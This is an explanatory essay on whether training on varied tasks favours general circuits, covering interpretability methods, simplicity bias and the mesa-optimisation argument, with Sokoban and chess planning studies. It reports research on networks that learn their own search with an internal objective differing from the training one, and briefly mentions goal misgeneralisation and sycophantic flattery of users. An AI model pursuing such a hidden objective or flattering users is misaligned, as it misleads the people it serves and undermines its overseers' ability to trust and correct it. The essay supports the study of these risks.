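# Why training on diverse tasks may favour general over specialised circuits in neural networks

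## What it means for a network's internal parts to be general or specialised

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A network that learns many tasks can develop a separate, specialised mechanism for each one, or general mechanisms that serve many tasks and sometimes work on new ones. Researchers want to know whether training on a greater variety of tasks favours general mechanisms. The answer would help predict what a network will do on inputs that its training data did not cover.

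### Networks, training and circuits

A network takes numerical input, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic and gives an output. The loss is a formula that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones on the training examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the loss, then shifts each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. No programmer writes the resulting mechanism, so researchers have to experiment on the trained network to find out what it is.

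Many of those experiments use transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe its structure as a shared channel, the residual stream, that runs through the whole model. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and MLP blocks process each position separately. Both read from the channel and add their results back to it, so any part can influence any later part. Transformers can also do in-context learning, which means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. A language model given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually translate the fourth correctly.

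A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that carries out an identifiable computation. The network uses a shared circuit for more than one task and a specialised circuit for only one task or a narrow set of inputs.

### General solutions, shared circuits and broad strategies

People use "general" for at least three properties of a network. A general solution is a method that also works on tasks from the same family that the network wasn't trained on. Its opposite, a memorising solution, relies on stored information about the particular training tasks or examples. A shared circuit, as described above, is a feature of the network's internal structure. A broadly applied strategy is a behaviour that appears in many situations, whether or not it is right for them. Inferring one of these properties from another often leads to a wrong conclusion.

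Models can count in a general way without using the same circuit for pictures and text. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested three models that accept both images and text on five tasks, each in a picture form and a text form. In the counting task, the models counted objects in a picture or words in a list. The models scored well above chance on both forms of the tasks. The counting pictures were generated, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. But across the five tasks, the picture and text circuits shared on average only 18% of their components.

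Conversely, a circuit can be shared across tasks without being a general solution to them. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and exam questions, from the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Seventeen components appeared in all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. These components are more likely to perform steps that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a usable internal form, than to implement a single method for both doing sums and answering exam questions.

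A strategy can apply broadly without being a general solution. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained with rewards to play a video game in which the coin it had to collect was always in the same place. When the experimenters placed the coin at random, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level but often skipped the coin.

What looks like one broad strategy can also rely on several mechanisms. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them too much, is an example. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations (the numbers its parts produce on a given input) when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. Each behaviour had its own direction in the activations, and adding or subtracting that direction changed the behaviour but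 barely affected the others. The two kinds of agreement shared a direction in the early layers and separated only in later ones, so even within one model, whether two behaviours share a mechanism can depend on the layer.

Specialisation also comes in degrees. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights of a 7-billion-weight language model that few inputs use. They estimated how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift in a given direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. The average loss rises sharply along directions that many inputs rely on, but stays almost flat along those that matter only for a few memorised passages. They then removed the flat directions from three layers. Verbatim recitation fell to between 3% and 16% of its former level, while logical reasoning stayed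 at 95% to 106%. Arithmetic and recall of facts without a source text fell in between, at 66% to 74% and 74% to 86%. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Either the model had memorised many sums or exact calculation needs narrowly used weights, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

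### Simplicity bias

Many solutions usually fit the training data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one over the others, and simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards solutions with short descriptions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained networks to learn functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. Each network trained on the correct labels for 64 of the strings and then had to label the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit all the training labels, and a learner that picked one of them at random would label the other 64 strings no better than chance. The networks did much better when the target function was simple.

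To check that simplicity bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it. In one type of network, they could do this by starting training from larger random weights. The altered networks still fitted all 64 training labels but made many more errors than the original networks on the unseen strings when the target was simple. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

Let a function's complexity K be the length in bits of its shortest description, which the researchers approximated with a compression measure. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. In the ordinary networks, the chance that random weights express any one of them falls roughly like 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so the complex functions do not dominate the simple ones despite outnumbering them. In the altered networks, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times more likely than the average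 function, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of complex functions.

This is good evidence that training favours some functions, meaning mappings from inputs to outputs, over others. It is weaker evidence about circuits, because two networks can compute the same function with different internal parts, one with shared machinery and one with duplicates. To favour sharing itself, training also needs something that penalises or limits the machinery. This could be weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, or limited capacity, meaning a limit on how much a network of a given size can store or compute.

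### The break-even calculation

A little arithmetic shows how such a cost could make the number of tasks matter. Suppose that storing a separate solution takes s bits per task, so that N tasks take N·s bits. A general method takes g bits once, plus a bits per task for whatever is particular to that task. The general method is shorter when

g + a·N < s·N, that is, when N > g/(s − a).

If s = 500, a = 20 and g = 48,000, the break-even point is 48,000/480 = 100 tasks, where both descriptions take 50,000 bits. With ten tasks, separate storage takes 5,000 bits and the general method takes 48,200. With a thousand, separate storage takes 500,000 bits and the general method takes 68,000. These values are illustrative, but any general method with a fixed overhead saves bits overall only if there are enough tasks to offset it. A trade-off of this kind underlies the 2019 argument about mesa-optimisers,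 which are trained networks that themselves search for outputs that score well on an internal objective.

The calculation assumes that the tasks share structure. If they are random, knowing some of them doesn't help with the next, so a is as large as s and the general method never becomes shorter, however many tasks there are. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that capacity, a network with 20,000 weights holds about 72,000 bits, enough to store 144 of the tasks above separately, or the general method together with the particulars of 1,200. Between 100 and 144 tasks, the general method takes fewer bits but either solution fits, so capacity alone does not force the network to generalise. On real text, Morris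 and colleagues found that models memorised until their capacity was full and only then began to replace memorised detail with reusable patterns. The conversion from weights to bits is rough, though. A similar measurement in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per weight for a different family of small transformers.

The other assumption, that training finds short descriptions, can't be taken for granted. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, define the total description length as |H| + |D:H|, the bits that encode the network plus the bits that encode the data given the network. (The break-even calculation compares only |H|, for two solutions that fit equally well.) They took small networks that perfectly predicted strings such as matched brackets, and ran gradient descent starting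 from those weights. The networks drifted away from the perfect solution and did worse on test strings, whether training penalised squared weights, absolute weights or neither.

A separate experiment replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary search. When the search minimised description length, it kept the 113-bit network for matched brackets, but when it penalised squared weights instead, it ended with a 1,140-bit network. A small weight can still take many digits to write down, so weight decay is at best a rough proxy for description length. These were tiny networks trained on artificial languages, and large transformers may behave differently. Still, gradient descent can fail to settle on a general method even when that method has the shorter description.

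### Number, spread and kind

The N in the calculation is the number of training tasks, which is the most common measure of task diversity. But many tasks can be nearly identical, so Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, also varied how widely the tasks were spread. Each task was a hidden list of ten coefficients, and a transformer had to predict the next output of the corresponding linear formula from examples in its input. Each list is a point on a sphere, and the training points came from a cap on that sphere. The researchers raised the cap's half-angle from 15° (all tasks alike) to 180° (the whole sphere) and varied the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048.

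When trained on many tasks from a narrow cap, the transformer handled new tasks inside the cap but failed on those outside it. Its solution was general for one family of tasks but specialised within a larger one, so anyone calling a solution general has to specify the family. Experimenters use the term "diversity threshold" for the level of task diversity above which training produces the general solution. Diversity here can mean the number of tasks or how widely they are spread.

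Tasks can also differ in kind. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024) uses "task diversity" to mean a mixture of distinct classes of function. The break-even calculation suggests that adding new kinds of task could have a different effect from adding more tasks of one kind. More tasks of one kind share the same fixed description length g, but a new kind may add a fixed length of its own. The shortest description could then be one general method per kind.

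What counts as one task is uncertain, because a network may process an experimenter's single task as several. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 136 pairs of variants, each pair from the same nominal task. Circuits found on one variant often failed on the other.

### Testing whether tasks share a circuit

Ablation removes a part's activity, for instance by setting its output to zero, to measure which abilities get worse. Patching replaces the activity with activity from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one part's activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the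 answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each part shows where the model handles the landmark. It does not pick out parts that deal with English grammar, because the two prompts have the same grammar. Copying activity from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, and copying in the opposite direction shows which parts are sufficient to restore it.

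Researchers test whether tasks share parts by identifying the parts one task uses and measuring how much they contribute to another. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) finds the 0.1% of neurons on which one task depends most, overwrites them while the model performs a different task, and measures the loss of accuracy. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes the converse test, which leaves only the connections of task B's circuit intact, corrupts all the others, and compares the remaining performance on task A with what A's own circuit preserves.

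Counting the parts that two circuits share takes less computation, but it can mislead in either direction. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. Circuits for two different tasks, found by the same method, had an overlap of 0.56, while circuits for the same task, found by two different methods, had an overlap of only 0.23. When circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points under one method and 5.4 under the other. When circuits were made of single neurons, the gap was 27 to 29 points. The same models therefore look more specialised when studied at the level of single neurons than at the level of whole heads and blocks.

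Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that they use different mechanisms either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits extracted from inputs in different frequency bands. The circuits had different parts, yet one could replace another with 81% to 99% efficiency. In a control network that had two separate routes to an answer, the efficiency was about zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about methods for finding circuits. Two methods both found circuits whose parts closely matched those of the known circuits, but the circuits from one method reproduced the model's behaviour better.

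Causal tests can also miss what a part does. When an attention head is disabled, a backup head sometimes takes over, so the measured damage understates what the first head normally does. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Patching parts one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised class of cubic interactions, where such patching misses 30% of the dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. For these reasons, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for combined evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

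## The mesa-optimisation argument: mazes, search and a limited training budget

The break-even calculation shows when a general method is shorter than separate solutions, but not what that method would look like. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, suggested that the network might learn to search. It would generate possible responses to each situation and pick one that scored well on an internal objective, rather than store a response for every situation in advance. Such a network is a mesa-optimiser, and the training process that produces it is the base optimiser. The network's search procedure would be an extreme case of a shared circuit, because it would serve every situation.

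Their definition depends on how a system works internally rather than on what it does. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although its designer did. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network can learn the game without learning to search. The difference matters for safety because a network that searches has an objective of its own, which may not match the one used in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors might learn to head for red things instead.

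### Why varied situations might favour search

The argument starts from how much selection good performance requires. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options, so picking one policy (a rule that gives an action for each situation) out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The base optimiser can do some of this selection during training by tuning the network's heuristics, or rules of thumb, and the network can do the rest at run time by searching among possible actions. Heuristics have to work in every situation, while a search only has to find a good action for the current one, even if nothing like it came up in training.

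In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Hubinger and colleagues thought search did well in these games because play can lead to so many different positions.

A search procedure is also a compressed form of the policy it produces. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger compared an optimiser with a lookup table that gives exactly the same responses. The table is fast but must contain every response. The optimiser is slower because it compares options each time, but its description only needs to include an objective and a search method. A base optimiser biased towards short descriptions would therefore favour the search procedure.

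If the base optimiser prefers short descriptions strongly enough, a single training task could be enough to favour a general method. Suppose a network receives a maze as input and must output a path from start to finish, but is trained on only one very long maze. If the path passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each, a list of the turns takes 5,000 bits. A program that finds a path through any maze might take 2,000. The numbers are illustrative, but the example comes from the 2019 paper. A base optimiser that selected for short descriptions would choose the program, and the network could then solve mazes it had never seen. In the break-even calculation, this is the case where N = 1 but s is larger than g + a. Longer solutions can therefore favour a general method, just as more tasks can.

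Compression only works if the tasks have structure in common. Chess, Go and shogi have enormous numbers of positions, but the same tree search guided by heuristics plays well from all of them. A classifier trained on random labels would gain nothing from search because the labels have no such structure, which is also why random tasks never reach a break-even point.

### The budget model

Hubinger and colleagues put the first of these arguments into a small model. Training can apply P bits of selection in total, and the network will face N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building an optimiser that contributes x bits of selection at run time costs f(x) bits of the training budget. Training divides what remains among the N situations as tuning, so each situation receives a total of

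(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the model, training settles on the x that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds a full bit in every situation, but it uses f′(x) bits of training that would have added f′(x)/N bits per situation if used for tuning. Extra search therefore increases the total until f′(x) = N. If each further bit of search takes more training than the last, a larger N means more search.

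The paper doesn't specify f. If, for illustration, f(x) = x²/4 and P = 10,000, the best x is 2N, which uses N² bits of training.

| Situations (N) | Training bits spent on the optimiser | Tuning per situation | Search per situation (x) | Total | Total without an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9,999 | 2 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 990 | 20 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

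With one situation, an optimiser is barely worth building. With a hundred, the whole budget goes to the optimiser, which doubles the selection that each situation receives. Variety still makes the problem much harder, because even with search the total for each situation falls from 10,001 bits to 200.

The budget P does not appear in the condition f′(x) = N, so a larger budget leaves the best amount of search unchanged (unless the budget was limiting it) but makes it a smaller share of the total. With P = 1,000,000 and N = 100, the network still does 200 bits of search, but each situation also gets 9,900 bits of tuning. Search dominates only when variety is large relative to the training budget. Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that the systems of 2019 probably relied on heuristics, because they used far more computation in training than at run time.

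However, Hubinger argued on AXRP that more training could also make mesa-optimisers more likely. A long training run has time to find the simplest solution that fits the data, while a short one may stop at the first one it finds. The budget model leaves out this effect, which works against the one it describes.

In the example, the amount of search rises smoothly with N. Suppose instead that search doesn't work at all until training has spent 900 bits on it. The net gain from an optimiser would then be N − 900/N, which is positive only when N is above 30. The best x would jump from 0 to 60 at that point, so the model would have a diversity threshold.

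### Two questionable assumptions

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted the argument on a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where commenters challenged the model's assumptions. One commenter disputed the assumption that the cost f(x) does not depend on N, arguing that efficient optimisers rely on knowledge of the particular problem, so an optimiser for more varied problems would have to contain more such knowledge. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the links never form a loop, but hard in general. The authors replied that the cost does depend on N to some degree, but that they expected situations to differ mainly in how much optimisation they need. A strong enough dependence would change the model's result. If the cost in the example grew in proportion to N, as N·x²/4, the best x would be 2 bits whether there were ten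 situations or a thousand.

The other assumption is that each situation needs a completely different policy. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, handled many tasks with the same method of predicting text. Suppose that a tenth of all tuning helps in every situation and the rest has to be divided among them. In the example with 100 situations, training should then put about 84 bits into the optimiser instead of 10,000, and it should never put in more than 100, however many situations there are. Since real tasks usually overlap, the assumption of completely different policies is probably the model's weakest. Variety still favours general mechanisms when tasks overlap, but these can be shared heuristics that involve no search.

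### What else would make a mesa-optimiser more or less likely

Even if a mesa-optimiser would perform best, gradient descent can find it only if a series of gradual improvements leads to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. A mesa-optimiser may be hard to reach because much of its optimisation algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

A larger network can express more algorithms, so a mesa-optimiser is more likely to be among them. But a network of limited size has to fit as much performance as it can into its weights, which favours compressed policies. The paper doesn't say which effect is stronger, so it doesn't clearly predict what happens as networks grow.

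A penalty on description length should favour search over a long list of heuristics, while a penalty on running time should favour answers worked out in advance. Hubinger agreed on AXRP that selecting for shallow networks, which have few layers and so finish quickly, would work against search. The 2019 paper goes further and conjectures that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimiser.

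Memory makes a network more likely to learn search, because storing intermediate results gives it more time to finish a computation. Recurrent networks can do this because they pass activations from one time step to the next. Search that programmers write into the system should make learned search less likely, since the network has less to gain from it. But Hubinger noted in the interview that a network might still learn its own search if the built-in one was the wrong kind for the problem.

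The paper also compares gradient descent with evolution. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this narrow channel favours compressible brain designs. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it lacks this source of pressure. The existence of human planners is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than it might seem.

Training on tasks that involve predicting people may also lead a network to learn search, because a network that can reason about how people pursue goals might reuse the same machinery to pursue its own. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* questioned this inference, noting that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise, and that the machinery for reasoning abstractly about arithmetic may differ from the machinery for doing sums.

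### Restricting the tasks

If variety encourages mesa-optimisation, keeping each system's tasks narrow might prevent it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest building many separate AI services that together cover what a single general system could do. The idea comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler calls this model comprehensive AI services. It can produce agents that pursue goals, but progress doesn't depend on such agents.

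The two proposals restrict different things, though. Drexler wants each system to have a bounded task, and argues that this is compatible with very broad knowledge. Machine translation, for example, is a single service, but the systems that provide it learn from text on every subject. In the budget model, the variety of situations in training is what matters, and translation systems are trained on many. Developers of today's language models reverse the order that task restriction would require, training the models on broad data first and adapting them to particular services afterwards.

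The maze example is also a problem for this proposal. If the preference for short descriptions is strong enough, training on one complicated task could produce a general search procedure, so restricting the number of tasks would reduce the risk without removing it.

### General methods that do not search

Both arguments for mesa-optimisation show, at most, that training favours some compact method that works across situations. Search is only one such method. In the maze example, another is to keep one hand on the wall, which leads out of any maze whose walls are all connected. This short rule works on unseen mazes without comparing candidate paths.

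The forum post *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best. A similar case came up in the discussion of the post. Gauss–Jordan elimination isn't search by this definition, because it solves systems of linear equations by a fixed series of steps and never considers a wrong answer. One commenter preferred to define search more broadly, as any process that accepts a problem from a wide class and returns a good solution. The commenter argued that people solve hard problems this way, mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies and seldom by checking options one at a time. The broader definition makes the 2019 argument easier to defend but its conclusion less specific, because nearly any sufficiently general problem-solver then counts as search.

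Commenters on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* debated whether heuristics could be enough without search. One doubted that even chess required search, noting that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, still plays well without its tree search, and that the agents that mastered the video games Dota and StarCraft had no built-in search. A co-author replied that, as far as they knew, AlphaZero without tree search was at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman. The network might also be doing some search internally.

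Another commenter invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, and after each turn the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code with no discernible relation to the original. After ten turns, the first bit of the string decides the winner. No pattern in the string shows which move is better, so a player apparently has to try out the possible sequences of moves. The first commenter accepted the example and limited the claim about heuristics to realistic tasks.

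Variety matters even in this game. If the game always begins with an empty string, a player has to move in only 1,023 positions, and a network could memorise the best move in each. A random starting string, which the commenter suggested for a one-player version, makes memorising impractical. Search seems to develop only when a network faces many different situations and no simpler regularity connects them.

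### Whether training prefers short programs

The compression argument also assumes that gradient descent selects for short descriptions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this. Human programmers like short programs because they take less time to write, and if computing time were unlimited, the shortest program would often be a search. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. In gradient descent, however, the network's size fixes how much computation is available, and training adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Search uses up computation that could have gone into a better policy. The post allows an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities to exploit, so little is lost by searching.

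John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied with two further reasons to expect search. Some heuristics are useful for very many kinds of problems, and search is recursive, so the same method can solve a problem and its subproblems. Both would justify using more of the network's limited computation for a search procedure, though neither shows that gradient descent can find such a procedure.

In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) argued that simplicity still matters in very large networks. The argument relies on double descent, in which errors on new data can fall as networks grow, rise around the size at which they can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. Beyond that size, a larger network fits the training data no better, so Hubinger inferred that it generalises better because the solution it finds is simpler. Rohin Shah, another alignment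 researcher, doubted in the comments that double descent happens in most realistic settings. Shah also thought that the case for mesa-optimisation shouldn't depend on it, and expected powerful AI systems to be too small, relative to their data, to reach the second fall in error.

John Maxwell raised a more basic problem in the same discussion. "Simple" can mean smooth or short to describe, and a tall square wave is easy to describe but not smooth. Penalising squared weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights to fewer digits shortens the description without making the function smoother. If gradient descent prefers smooth functions, it may never find the short programs that the 2019 argument depends on. Abudy and colleagues' experiments with small networks are consistent with this, since a penalty on squared weights did not keep those networks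 at the shorter solution. When AXRP's host asked whether optimisers are simple in the sense that matters for real networks, Hubinger thought it likely but had no strong results to support it.

### Loops in networks that have none

Even if training did favour short descriptions, a search that can be described briefly as a computer program might need a much longer description as a network. A program can contain the instructions for one round of search and repeat them in a loop. A feedforward network, in which information passes through each layer once, needs separate circuitry for every round. If one round takes 1,000 bits to describe, a hundred rounds take little more than 1,000 bits in a program but 100,000 in such a network.

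*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished forum post, uses this point against the 2019 paper. It adds that gradient descent adjusts each weight according to its own effect on the loss and cannot coordinate copies of the same operation in different layers. Genes don't have this difficulty, because a single mutation can create a structure that acts repeatedly during an organism's life. The writer withdrew the argument after finding a paper that reported a form of gradient descent inside a simplified one-layer transformer, but later largely reinstated it, arguing that the result applied only to very particular kinds of problems.

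Hubinger's remarks on AXRP partly answer the objection. A deep feedforward network could generate options in its early layers and refine them in later ones, which would be enough for a rudimentary search. Recurrent networks make search easier because they use the same weights at every step. A transformer falls in between. It applies the same weights at every position in the text, so it could evaluate several options in parallel, but each further round of refinement within a single pass needs its own layer.

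Language models also have a loop outside the single pass, because they generate one token at a time and read each token back as input. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore propose a plan, criticise it and try another with the same weights. This makes the objection much weaker for models that reason at length in text, but the objection is still a reason to doubt that a long search would develop inside a single pass.

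### Learning from examples instead of rewards

The 2019 argument is mostly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* suggested that supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict the correct outputs for given inputs, might also produce a mesa-optimiser if the training data were varied enough. The paper allows for this, saying that optimisation could arise in any learned system able to express it. The budget model does not require rewards either.

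The question matters more now that most large models are first trained to predict text. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesise that transformers perform so well because their architecture predisposes them to mesa-optimisation within a single forward pass. If that is right, the architecture could supply part of the optimiser, leaving less for training to build. But that part might be very different from the search through plans that the maze and chess examples suggest. A network that improved a prediction with five steps of gradient descent would have an internal objective, but it would compare very few candidates before answering.

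## Agents trained on many levels and goals: planning and world models

When the 2019 argument appeared, nobody had an example of a mesa-optimiser. The most closely studied candidate since then is a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is a good test of whether varied situations lead a network to learn search, because its levels vary widely under the same rules.

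### Success on new levels

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained Sokoban agents with model-free reinforcement learning, without giving them a planning algorithm or a model of how the game responds to moves. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, and it applies the same small sets of weights at every square. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

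After a billion steps of training on 900,000 levels, this network solved 99% of the test levels, none of which it had trained on. A feedforward network with about 25 times as many weights solved 96%. A network whose structure imitated a planning algorithm solved only 56%.

The researchers also trained agents on 10,000 and on 1,000 levels, and compared the main network with a smaller one that runs a single layer once per move. With 10,000 levels, the main network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on its training levels, and the smaller network's was 33.5 points lower. Both differences grew as the number of training levels fell.

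Training on more levels favoured a general method, as the break-even calculation predicts. The calculation doesn't explain why the smaller network, which had slightly less room for memorising, depended more on the levels it had seen. One possible reason is that it does only about a third as much computation per move as the main network, and a general method for Sokoban probably needs many steps of calculation.

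Agents trained on 1,000 levels also did worse on their own training levels than agents trained on more levels did on theirs. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels acts as a natural curriculum, in which early successes help the agent progress to harder levels. If so, part of the benefit of variety comes from easier exploration, not from the length of the solution.

### Plans in the activations

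An agent could still do well on new levels by using a large set of heuristics. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network had already computed much of its future behaviour.

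The predictions for all the squares together formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the decoded routes matched its later moves better.

To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the network represented the squares on the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Altering the last layer's activations this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Altering them in random directions had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

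Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard hard levels with a DRC they had trained. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the agent's move accordingly in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously get the box stuck. The corresponding figures for the agent's own planned path were only 7.1% and 20.7%, so the agent's moves depend mostly on its plan for the boxes.

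Agents also solved more levels when given extra time before their first move. Guez and colleagues found that up to ten idle steps at the start raised success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, and Taufeeque and colleagues later measured a gain of 4.7% from six. On the levels solved only with the extra time, the agent without it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Extra steps on an unchanged board would not improve the output of a table of fixed responses.

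The agent learned to delay without prompting, sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and giving it six idle steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles.

### From a plan to a search

A network can represent a plan without having searched for it by comparing alternatives. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any representation of how good a plan was in the network they studied. The benefit of thinking time also didn't correlate with how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search explicitly.

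A later analysis of the same network reached a different conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the weights build a plan. The network's memory consists of channels, each of which holds one number per square. In a "path channel" for the direction right, a high number on a square means that a box (or the agent) will move right from there. The process has four parts:

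1. Weights that respond to the picture of the board activate the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights copy this activity to the next square in the channel's direction, which extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker connections let a route turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The same extending weights carry it back along the route, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative emerge.
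4. Where two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one survives.

Clearing the stored activity of the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the competing directions left both routes active. The researchers also used these findings to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

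Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. They argue that the activity in the path channels works like an internal estimate of value that differs from the training reward. The reward includes a penalty for every step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects first, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

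The claim is reasonable under the 2019 definition, since the network develops competing routes and uses an internal score to choose between them. Like the program in the maze example, it can solve levels it has never seen. But the search procedure it has learned is specialised to Sokoban, because its weights encode how things move in that game.

The network's design also contributed to the planning. A DRC applies the same weights at every square, so training did not have to favour one rule for extending routes over a separate rule for each part of the board. It also runs the same layers repeatedly, which gives it the loop that an ordinary feedforward network lacks. Both features make a planner much shorter to describe, though neither forces a network to plan.

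### Look-ahead in a chess network

A transformer that plays chess has no such loop within a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights. The full engine also uses a hand-written tree search, but the researchers removed it and examined one pass through the network.

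The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Each had a single best line of at least three moves, starting with the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. They patched in activity from a slightly altered position, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

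They also found an attention head that often carried information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Removing this one connection had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

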